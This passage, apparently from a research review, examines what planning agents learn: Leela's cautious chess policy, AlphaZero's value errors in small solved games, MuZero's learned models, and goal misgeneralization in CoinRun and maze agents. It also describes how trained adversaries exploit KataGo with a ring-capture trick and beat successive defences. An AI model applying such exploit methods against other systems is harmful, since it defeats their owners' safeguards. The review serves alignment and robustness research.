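The researchers think positions like these most likely never occurred in training. Their measurements also show why training would keep a last layer that makes such mistakes. The table gives the cross-entropy between the policy and the search target, where lower is better:

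| Puzzles | Policy after layer 13 | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 |
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 |

The last layer lowers the loss by about 0.50 on solved puzzles and raises it by about 0.51 on forgotten ones. Across both sets, it lowers the average loss by about 0.23 because solved puzzles are more common. The reduction is probably larger in ordinary games, where quiet moves are more often right. This resembles the imagined chess network that prefers material and has learned most of the exceptions.

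### The value estimate misses the win too

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the network's value estimates for two positions, one after the winning move and one after the move that the policy preferred. The estimate was higher after the winning move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But the value estimate reflects the win only after the winning move has been played, so this result doesn't show that the network had detected the win when the policy preferred another move. In the puzzle position itself, the network gives a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the winning move, the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In the queen sacrifice, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

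The policy and the value estimate are therefore wrong together. A search just one move deep would nearly always reject the policy's choice.

The value estimate is also too low given that it is trained to predict the result of games in which both sides search. A player using the search would choose the winning move about 93% of the time, which alone should put the chance of winning at about 70% (0.931 × 75.6%). Instead, the network predicts 21.6%, which is close to what its policy would achieve by choosing moves without search. Averaging the value estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a 23.0% chance of winning.

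### Recovering the move with search

More search corrects nearly all of these mistakes. The table shows how often Leela plays the winning move in forgotten puzzles at different search budgets, measured in nodes (positions in the search tree). In the right-hand column, the policy read after layer 13 guides the search, while the value estimate still comes from the full network.

| Nodes | Normal network | Policy read after layer 13 |
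|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With one node, the program plays the move the policy ranks highest, so the normal network scores zero by definition. With more nodes, the search can reach the winning move despite its low prior, but the low prior slows it down. The normal network needs 32 nodes to do about as well as the policy from layer 13 does with 8.

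On solved puzzles, however, the last layer helps. The policy from layer 13 finds only 76.7% of the right moves with a one-node search, though it finds 98.6% with eight nodes. Removing the last layer would therefore fix some mistakes and create others, especially when there is little time to search.

### A leaning and an aim

Leela's policy network learned to look ahead, but it also learned a bias towards caution that sometimes overrides what the look-ahead finds. It is unclear whether the network pursues caution for its own sake or only as a rough guide to winning.

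The behaviour fits the definition of a proxy. Cautious play usually goes along with winning in games between strong players, but the network also plays the cautious move in forgotten puzzles, where it doesn't win. Its mistakes also cluster around sacrifices, as the better-labels hypothesis would predict for a network that relies on proxies its training didn't rule out.

But a network that only estimates which move wins could make the same mistakes. Suppose only one in ten sacrifices of a certain kind works, so the odds are 1:9. If look-ahead finds a promising line that is five times as likely when the sacrifice works as when it fails, the odds improve to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. The network should still prefer the quiet move, even though this sacrifice wins. The low value estimate at the puzzle position supports this explanation, because a network that valued caution for its own sake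 could predict the win correctly and still play the quiet move. The low estimate doesn't rule out the proxy explanation, though, since a policy and a value estimate that share most of their layers could share a bias.

The puzzles also make caution look more harmful than it is in normal games, because people selected positions where one surprising move wins. Other Leela networks of various sizes also lose correct solutions in their later layers, but Sandmann and colleagues patched, ablated and steered only one. They also haven't worked out how that network implements its caution, and Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents.

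The look-ahead gives some support to the carry-over hypothesis, which predicted that some form of it would appear inside the network. But it doesn't establish that training on search targets caused the look-ahead. No one has run the same experiments on an equally strong chess network trained by trial and error, and an agent trained that way on the box-pushing game Sokoban also learned to plan internally.

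Look-ahead does not by itself show which goal it serves, because a network could use it either to keep its pieces or to find checkmate. The steering experiment intervened after layer 13, when the head in layer 12 had already passed on its information about future moves. The same look-ahead led to a quiet move in the normal network and, in most forgotten puzzles, to the winning move in the steered one.

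## Small solved games and KataGo: where the learned judgement fails

Leela's lost solutions came from positions that its training had probably never reached. Nobody can list all such positions in chess or work out who should win each one, but a computer can do both for a small enough game. Researchers can then check a network's judgement in every position, including those that training skipped.

### Tic-tac-toe, position by position

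In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. The search ran only 25 simulations per move in the first two games and 50 in Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero with search soon played perfectly, which means drawing against a perfect opponent.

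Its value estimate was much less reliable. The researchers compared it with the true value of every legal position and squared the error, so predicting a certain loss in a won position gives an error of (1 - (-1))² = 4. About 4% of positions had an error above 3. The errors were largest in positions that came up rarely or never in training, and when the researchers started each training game from a random position instead, errors above 3 disappeared. So the network could represent the right values, but ordinary self-play had produced too few examples of those positions.

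Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board could also change the network's value estimate, even though it doesn't change who is winning. In other positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training allows this mismatch because it fits the policy and the value estimate to separate targets, without checking that they agree.

To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the value estimates into a second policy:

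$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

Here v(s_a) is the value estimate after move *a*. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's move probabilities and π_v. This measure is flawed because values only range from -1 to 1, so π_v can never strongly favour one move. If one move wins and eight lose, perfect value estimates give the winning move a probability of 48%. A search that always picks that move gets a disagreement score of ln(1/0.48) = 0.73, even though the two policies prefer the same move. This may partly explain why the program trained from random positions still scored high on disagreement.

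### Is search a crutch?

Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, argues that the network relies on search and never has to learn a general rule for choosing moves, because its policy only has to be good enough for an average over many simulations to come out right. The main evidence is the drop in playing strength when Grupen removed the search.

Part of that drop may come from Grupen's test method, which drew moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. Training on visit counts leaves some probability on inferior moves, so the network sometimes played them. If sound moves get 95% of the probability at each turn, the network plays four moves without a mistake only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Always playing the most probable move would have been a fairer test of what the network had learned.

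The researchers' remedy, VISA-VIS, also suggests that search isn't the main obstacle. It still trains the policy on search targets, but changes the training data in two ways. At some randomly chosen moves, the program follows π_v instead of the search. VISA-VIS also rotates, reflects or colour-swaps each position and adds to the training data the version whose value estimate is most inconsistent with the original's. In tic-tac-toe, its policy played much better without search than AlphaZero's did, though still not perfectly. So a network can learn a better rule from search targets if it trains on a better selection of positions.

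| | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe: positions with a value error above 3 | about 4% | 0.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe: average generalization error | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe: average value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe: policy-value disagreement | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four: average value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four: policy-value disagreement | 0.975 | 0.425 |

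The last four rows probably overstate the improvement. The two larger games have too many positions to check them all, so the researchers had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself in each, always choosing the move its search rated lowest. They kept the endgame positions where its value error was above 1, which left 10,241 positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Almost any other network would look better on these positions, because they were chosen for AlphaZero's errors. The rows for standard tic-tac-toe don't have this problem.

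### Perfect on the usual path

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero's moves in Connect Four with those of a perfect solver. AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 games of self-play, but on only 58.9% of 56 positions reached by random moves. Every one of the 60 games contained at least one mistake. The solver ranks quicker wins higher, which AlphaZero isn't trained to do, so some of these mistakes may have been slower ways to win.

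Mistakes like these can also corrupt the value estimate. In 117 of 814 positions where the player to move should have lost, that player won because the opponent made a mistake later. AlphaZero's value target for such a position is 1, although the true value is -1. Each game gives the policy a search target for every position but gives the value estimate only one result, so the value estimate has far less independent evidence to learn from. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) warns that this can slow how quickly the value estimate learns, and therefore how quickly the policy improves.

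Kong and colleagues then added a training term that pushed the policy towards the solver's moves. The clearest result came from Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On a 10×11 board, ordinary AlphaZero found the right move 47.4% of the time. With the solver's help, it found all 793 right moves in 60 games played from the normal start, but it still got 6 of 35 randomly reached positions wrong.

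### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go is too large to solve, so researchers need another way to find positions where strong programs fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to a novice on the research team, but it beats KataGo with a trick.

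A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring with moves a beginner would find, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

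| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The last setting takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo is already superhuman with a few hundred simulations.

Other Go programs share the weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick unaided. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Since a person can apply the idea in new games, KataGo must be misjudging a general type of position,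 not just one memorized sequence of moves.

### How the error passes through the search

The researchers' first adversary used a simpler trick. It got KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but had stopped working by 32 simulations per move. Search helps here because the game ends just one move after KataGo's pass, so even a small search reaches the real result.

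The capture of the ring is further away. Suppose it takes six more moves, three by each side, and KataGo's leaf evaluation is 0.98 at every position before the capture and -1 after it. The search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides. If that network doesn't detect the danger to the ring, the search will rarely try the attacker's moves. Suppose only 10% of simulations follow the right attacking move at each turn, and KataGo's replies never leave the line. One simulation in 1,000 (0.1³) then reaches the capture. A search of 1,600 simulations would therefore reach it once or twice, lowering the average evaluation from 0.98 to about 0.978.

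If the capture takes eight moves instead of six, only one simulation in 10,000 reaches it, so a trap two moves longer needs about ten times as much search. Real searches need somewhat less, because once a simulation reaches the capture, later ones return to it more often.

The adversary seems to have learned to exploit this. In games it won against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. With 10 million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves.

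The researchers also took ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win when using 1,600 simulations. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion. Unlimited search would eventually correct the error, but that helps little in practice.

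This also limits what a network can learn from distillation. In Leela's lost solutions, the search target was right and the network failed to match it, but in these ten Go positions, a search about as large as the ones KataGo trains on chose the wrong move. Training on its output would have reinforced the mistake. Self-play results may not correct it either, because an opponent with the same blind spot may never attack the ring. The ring then survives, and the game result appears to confirm that it was safe.

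### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one.

KataGo's developers had already tried the most direct defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but retrained versions still won. One of them beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 simulations per move and 56% at 65,536. Another found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. It induced KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a board position stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper searches.

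The second defence alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest adversary. The final defender beat every adversary it had trained against. But the next adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, and another, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512. The separately trained adversary won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defender's training provided some protection. That training also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and the final defender lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from.

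The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer suggested that it had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can connect distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play until it reached roughly the level of top human players. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 simulations. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 simulations.

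That makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent is itself may never have to learn how rings of stones get captured.

The new rings differ from the old ones in size, location and the shape of the group inside, but people find them all about equally easy to handle. The retrained networks learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the rule that covers them all. This supports Grupen's claim about missing general rules better than the tic-tac-toe result does, though it suggests that the cause is the choice of training positions more than search.

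### Would trial and error have done better?

In online discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter cited the KataGo attacks as evidence that planning fails when an opponent can exploit errors in the planner's value estimates. A critic replied that model-free agents tend to be even more vulnerable, and that DeepMind moved from AlphaGo's policy gradients to AlphaZero because of such blind spots. If that was the reason, the KataGo attacks show that the change didn't remove them.

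The critic is right that planning during play helps. As KataGo searches more, the ring attack succeeds less often and the passing trick stops working. One earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random legal moves and passed when that would win. With four simulations per move, the network was much harder to beat.

But these comparisons don't involve a model-free agent. KataGo's network learned from search targets, so removing its search at play time doesn't show how a network trained by trial and error would have fared. Similar attacks had worked on simulated humanoid robots trained without tree search, but those robots were far from expert, which could explain their failures. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a model-free method, DeepNash, might solve the problem. It plays the board game Stratego by approximating a strategy that no opponent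 can exploit, but they didn't test it on Go. A fair comparison would need two equally strong Go networks, one trained on search targets and one by trial and error, with equal effort spent attacking each.

### Wrong aims or wrong beliefs

A program that loses its ring of stones could be pursuing the wrong goal, or it could be trying to win but misjudging how the position will turn out. The difference matters for repairs, because better information corrects a misjudgement but can make a program with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

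KataGo with search looks like a case of wrong belief. In eight of the ten positions, more search was enough to make it choose a winning move, with no change to the network or the reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent ran past a coin that was visible on the screen. The passing trick also suggests a wrong belief. Just before the end of those games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points, which would make passing sensible, but KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86.

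The argument that KataGo has the wrong aim starts from the network's ratings of positions, which guide the search for most of the game. High ratings and wins went together in training, but at the ring they no longer do, and KataGo follows the ratings. By the usual test for aims, then, KataGo pursues highly rated positions, and winning is only what the ratings were trained to predict.

This argument treats every misjudgement as a wrong aim, but a player who wanted only to win would also follow a mistaken estimate. A better sign of a wrong aim would be a program that kept favouring, for example, large groups of stones after its own estimate showed that doing so was losing the game. KataGo doesn't seem to do this, since its estimated chance of winning drops sharply once it detects the capture.

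The mistakes cluster around one type of position and enter the search through leaf evaluations, as the better-labels hypothesis predicted. But a false belief about rings would produce the same cluster, and an adversary trained to win will concentrate on whatever weakness it finds.

The cause is harder to identify for the policy network alone. It might neglect the ring because the network misjudges the danger, or because it has learned a habit of ignoring enemy moves in areas where it is strong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network respond very differently when a single stone breaks the ring. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. Experimenters could alter the activity of these channels in a ring position until the value estimate reflects the danger, then check whether the policy starts to save the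 ring. If it still plays elsewhere, the habit is the better explanation.

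## MuZero: planning in a model built to predict reward

A long enough search can correct KataGo's judgement of a ring, because the rules of Go let the search reach the capture itself. DeepMind's MuZero searches without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learns a model from experience and plans inside that model. MuZero matches AlphaZero at board games and also plays Atari video games, where rewards arrive throughout play. But its search compares rewards that MuZero itself predicts, so training also has to get the planner's objective right.

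### Planning without the rules

MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function *h* turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does for a board:

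$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The superscript counts imagined steps. The search applies *h* once, at the root, and each simulation then uses *g* and *f* to add one hidden state to the tree.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero replaces nearly all of this with a learned model. It still filters out illegal moves at the root, but deeper in the tree it relies on the network having learned to give them almost no probability. The search can continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

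MuZero's learned model changes the dispute over whether the search pursues reward. AlphaZero's simulations return the actual result when they reach the end of a game, but MuZero's return only predictions, even on the last move. Unlimited simulations would find the best policy for the learned model, which is the best policy for the real game only if the model's predictions are right. If programmers reversed the scoring of Go without retraining either system, AlphaZero's search would adapt in the last few moves, while MuZero would play as before to the end.

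In Go, searching with MuZero's predictions worked about as well as AlphaZero's search with the true rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as its training searches. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the program already did well when it followed its policy network without searching. The researchers suggest that the policy had learned to internalize the benefits of search.

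### Rewards, values and moves as targets

Training takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the hidden state at its start, and runs the dynamics function forward for five steps using the actions the program actually took. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

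Here *u* is the observed reward, π the search probabilities and *z* the value target. In board games, *z* is the final result, as in AlphaZero, and the reward term drops out. Atari games can last 30 minutes, so there MuZero uses an n-step return:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The return is the sum of the next *n* = 10 rewards and ν, the value that the search computed ten steps later, all discounted by γ = 0.997 per step. Using a later estimate this way is called bootstrapping. If the only reward in those ten steps is 10 points on the third, and the later search value is 50, the target is 0.997² × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 50, or about 58.5. About 83% of that comes from the program's own estimate, so the value network can learn its own errors, the same risk as in training AlphaZero on *q*.

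MuZero's loss never compares a predicted hidden state with the screen that later appeared. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the transition from one hidden state to the next has no training target of its own. The model can therefore leave out anything that doesn't help to predict reward, value or the search's moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, since predicting every pixel uses much of a model's capacity on irrelevant detail.

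### Value equivalence

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the theory behind such models. It uses the Bellman update, which recomputes a state's value from the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

A model has its own rewards *r* and transition probabilities *p*. It is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies π and functions *v* if both produce the same updates for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a value-equivalent model can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

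Those aspects may matter for the next task. Suppose a room contains a coin and a gem, each on the left or the right, and only the coin earns reward. Two layouts that differ only in the gem's position give every sequence of moves the same reward, so the model can represent both with the same hidden state and still predict reward perfectly. If the experimenters then reward the gem instead, no search from that hidden state can reveal where the gem is. If the gem is equally likely to be on either side, the first guess is right half the time, however long the search runs. A new reward predictor wouldn't help unless the representation function changed too.

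The same problem would arise if MuZero trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end. Its reward predictions, like the search targets, could fit either reaching the coin or reaching the right end, so the hidden state needn't represent the coin. The search could then plan a route to the wall, and the policy network would learn to copy it. This follows from the losses and isn't an experimental result.

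### Where the model can be trusted

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether the learned model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions would actually earn.

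For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even within the five or ten steps the model trained on. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. Models saved early in training on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander made large errors in evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. An early model may therefore fail to assign a higher value to a much better policy.

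He and colleagues also ran searches without the policy network's guidance, giving every action the same prior. To test the model alone, they replaced the value estimates at the leaves with random play inside the model. Unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned priors, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the priors steered the search towards action sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

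In MuZero, the network's existing policy pulls the search target towards itself, as in Grill and colleagues' formula. It also affects how reliable the outcome estimates are, because the model learned mostly from actions that policy favours. The search can compare those actions quite well, but a target far from the current policy would depend on the model's least accurate predictions.

He et al. suspect that MuZero's success comes more from the representations it gains by learning a model than from planning with that model. Their test was harsher than normal use, though, because it left out the value network that MuZero usually applies at the leaves of the search tree. With the value network, planning clearly beat sampling moves from the policy network in all three games.

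### What the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much planning contributes at each stage. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9×9 Go, simulated robot control and the box-pushing game Sokoban. In these scores, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% that of full MuZero:

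| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| For training targets only | 68.5% |
| For choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and for choosing actions when tested | 100% |

Better targets add 21.8 percentage points, better actions add 20.0, and using both adds 43.6, so the two benefits are largely separate. Better targets help through what the agent learns from the search in each state, and better actions help through the states it reaches by following the search.

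A network trained with search keeps about 90% of its full score when it acts without search. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time. But the tasks tested may not demand much planning, since limiting search to two steps during training still gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. High scores without search are therefore weak evidence that the network learned to look ahead on its own.

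When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, the agents performed much worse. This happened even when the search used the true simulator, which left the value estimates as the only learned part. They attribute the drop to large value errors for actions that the policy rarely takes. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the value estimates after each move would nearly always have corrected the policy's choice. Value estimates can correct the policy only where they are accurate for the alternative actions.

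Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar surroundings. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Planning with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Planning with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would achieve. They conclude that search can't make up for policy and value estimates that don't generalize, and that it's unclear whether a model is needed when the estimates do generalize.

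### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, give planning a somewhat better report. They used Procgen, a suite of 16 video games that includes CoinRun, training agents on 500 levels of each game and testing them on new ones. A score of 1 is the maximum possible:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
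| Q-learning (model-free) | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also predicts its future hidden states | 0.64 |

The agents shared the same network design, so this is a fairly direct comparison between search and model-free training. MuZero leads by 0.14, but the Q-learning agent gains 0.09 of that by learning a model, without planning. That supports He and colleagues' suspicion about representations. We can't tell from the scores which goal the agents learned, because standard CoinRun levels keep the coin at the right end in both training and testing, so an agent heading for the wall would score just as well.

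The last two rows add self-supervision, which uses training targets taken from the observations rather than from reward. In the game Chaser, MuZero's ordinary hidden state no longer contained the player's exact position when the model ran five steps ahead. Adding screen reconstruction preserved it. The player's position matters for reward, so training on reward, value and moves had failed to preserve even some task-relevant information.

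New tasks were much harder than new levels. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns a set of tasks, such as pushing or picking up objects, and then faces tasks with different reward functions. Success rates fell steeply:

| | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with screen reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
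| New tasks, after further training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after further training | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Without further training, MuZero transfers to new tasks better than Q-learning does, but it still fails at least 73% of the time. A model-free agent trained on the new tasks does far better than a planner without that training.

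Anand and colleagues suggest that these failures may occur because the model's data favour the training tasks and because the model may over-represent features that were useful there. The agent also has to discover what the new task rewards from only 15 frames of history, so it could know how to push a block and still fail because it doesn't know that pushing it is the goal. The low scores therefore don't show how much of the failure comes from missing knowledge of the world and how much from missing knowledge of the goal.

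### When the reward changes

The reward-change test removes some of that uncertainty, because the agent experiences the new reward before being tested. Results from van Seijen and colleagues suggest that too little search wasn't the reason MuZero fell short of an ideal planner in the hill-driving version, since doubling the simulations from 50 to 100 barely changed the outcome. The amount of random noise at the root mattered more. Halving the noise from its best setting raised regret to about 2.6 times as much, and doubling the noise nearly doubled regret.

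Wan and colleagues trace part of the problem to MuZero's bootstrapped targets. MuZero stores each search value when it visits a state and later trains on the stored value. For states far from the devalued exit, these values still reflect the old reward, and replaying them trains the network on the old values again. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, recalculates old value targets by running new searches, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That should reduce the problem, although rewards recorded before the change would still be out of date.

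Programs whose models predict observations as well as reward can fail to adapt to a changed reward too. Wan and colleagues tested two of them, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm with two targets. When the programs kept their old data, they continued to overestimate the reward at the target whose reward had been lowered. When the experimenters cleared the data, the programs learned the new reward there but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

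Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, propose separating the reward from the rest of the model. Their model predicts a few properties that people can read, such as the agent's coordinates, and computes the reward only from those. If reaching a goal square earns 1, the expected reward is

$$P(x = x_{\text{goal}}) \times P(y = y_{\text{goal}})$$

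Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 multiply to 0.72. A programmer can move the goal by replacing its two coordinates, and the search can immediately plan for the new reward. The method works only if someone chooses the right properties in advance and the new task depends on those same properties. If the model learns them from reward alone, it may give them meanings that work only for the original task. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that most research on learned models still focuses on performance in a single task.

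### A better model with the wrong objective

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the results of actions, and a learned reward model, which scores those results. A better transition model usually makes the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent also becomes more competent at reaching the wrong outcome, so goal misgeneralization gets worse.

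Suppose a level offers one plan that reaches a coin worth 10 and another that reaches a wall worth nothing. Because of errors in the transition model, the agent reaches its preferred destination only 60% of the time and the other one 40%. A perfect transition model would raise the agent's average reward from 6 to 10 if the reward model correctly predicts more reward for the coin, but lower it from 4 to 0 if the reward model predicts more for the wall.

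The argument applies less neatly to MuZero, which trains its transitions and reward predictions together. Self-supervision comes closest to improving the transitions alone, since it adds information about the world but none about what earns reward. If MuZero trained with self-supervision on levels where the coin was always by the wall, it might well get better at reaching the wall, which could make the agent worse if its weights were then frozen. But its hidden state would also be more likely to include the coin, which would make the mistake easier to correct with new training.

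Wrong aims are also harder to separate from wrong beliefs in MuZero than in KataGo. More search often exposed KataGo's misjudgements, but a longer search in MuZero uses the same reward predictions, so it can't expose an error in them. An agent that predicts reward at the wall has a false belief about reward, but as long as its weights stay fixed, it acts like an agent that aims for the wall.

Ngo and colleagues would count the outcomes that such a reward model favours as the agent's goals, provided the model represents them robustly. They add that a single network trained without an explicit model could have goals in the same sense if it learned to represent outcomes and plans in its activations.

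## Maze and Sokoban agents trained by trial and error

To find out what search training adds, we need to know what networks learn without it. If trial and error also produces planners, the look-ahead in Leela's network is weak evidence that training on search targets caused it. The trial-and-error agents that researchers have studied most closely solve mazes or play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

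### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues distinguished "move right" from "move to the wall" by giving CoinRun levels an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to the estimate. But the agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far.

How often an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it aims for the coin, because the coin often lies on its route anyway. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

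A little variety in training is enough to fix this in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues found other proxies in mazes. In one game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

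In another maze, the rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had therefore learned to follow colour more than shape, although nothing in training favoured either.

The third game raises a problem like that of material in chess. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Keys had been a means to reward,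 and they became a proxy for it. AlphaZero's training contains many games in which grabbing material loses, but this agent had rarely encountered keys it didn't need.

### How many levels have to separate the aims

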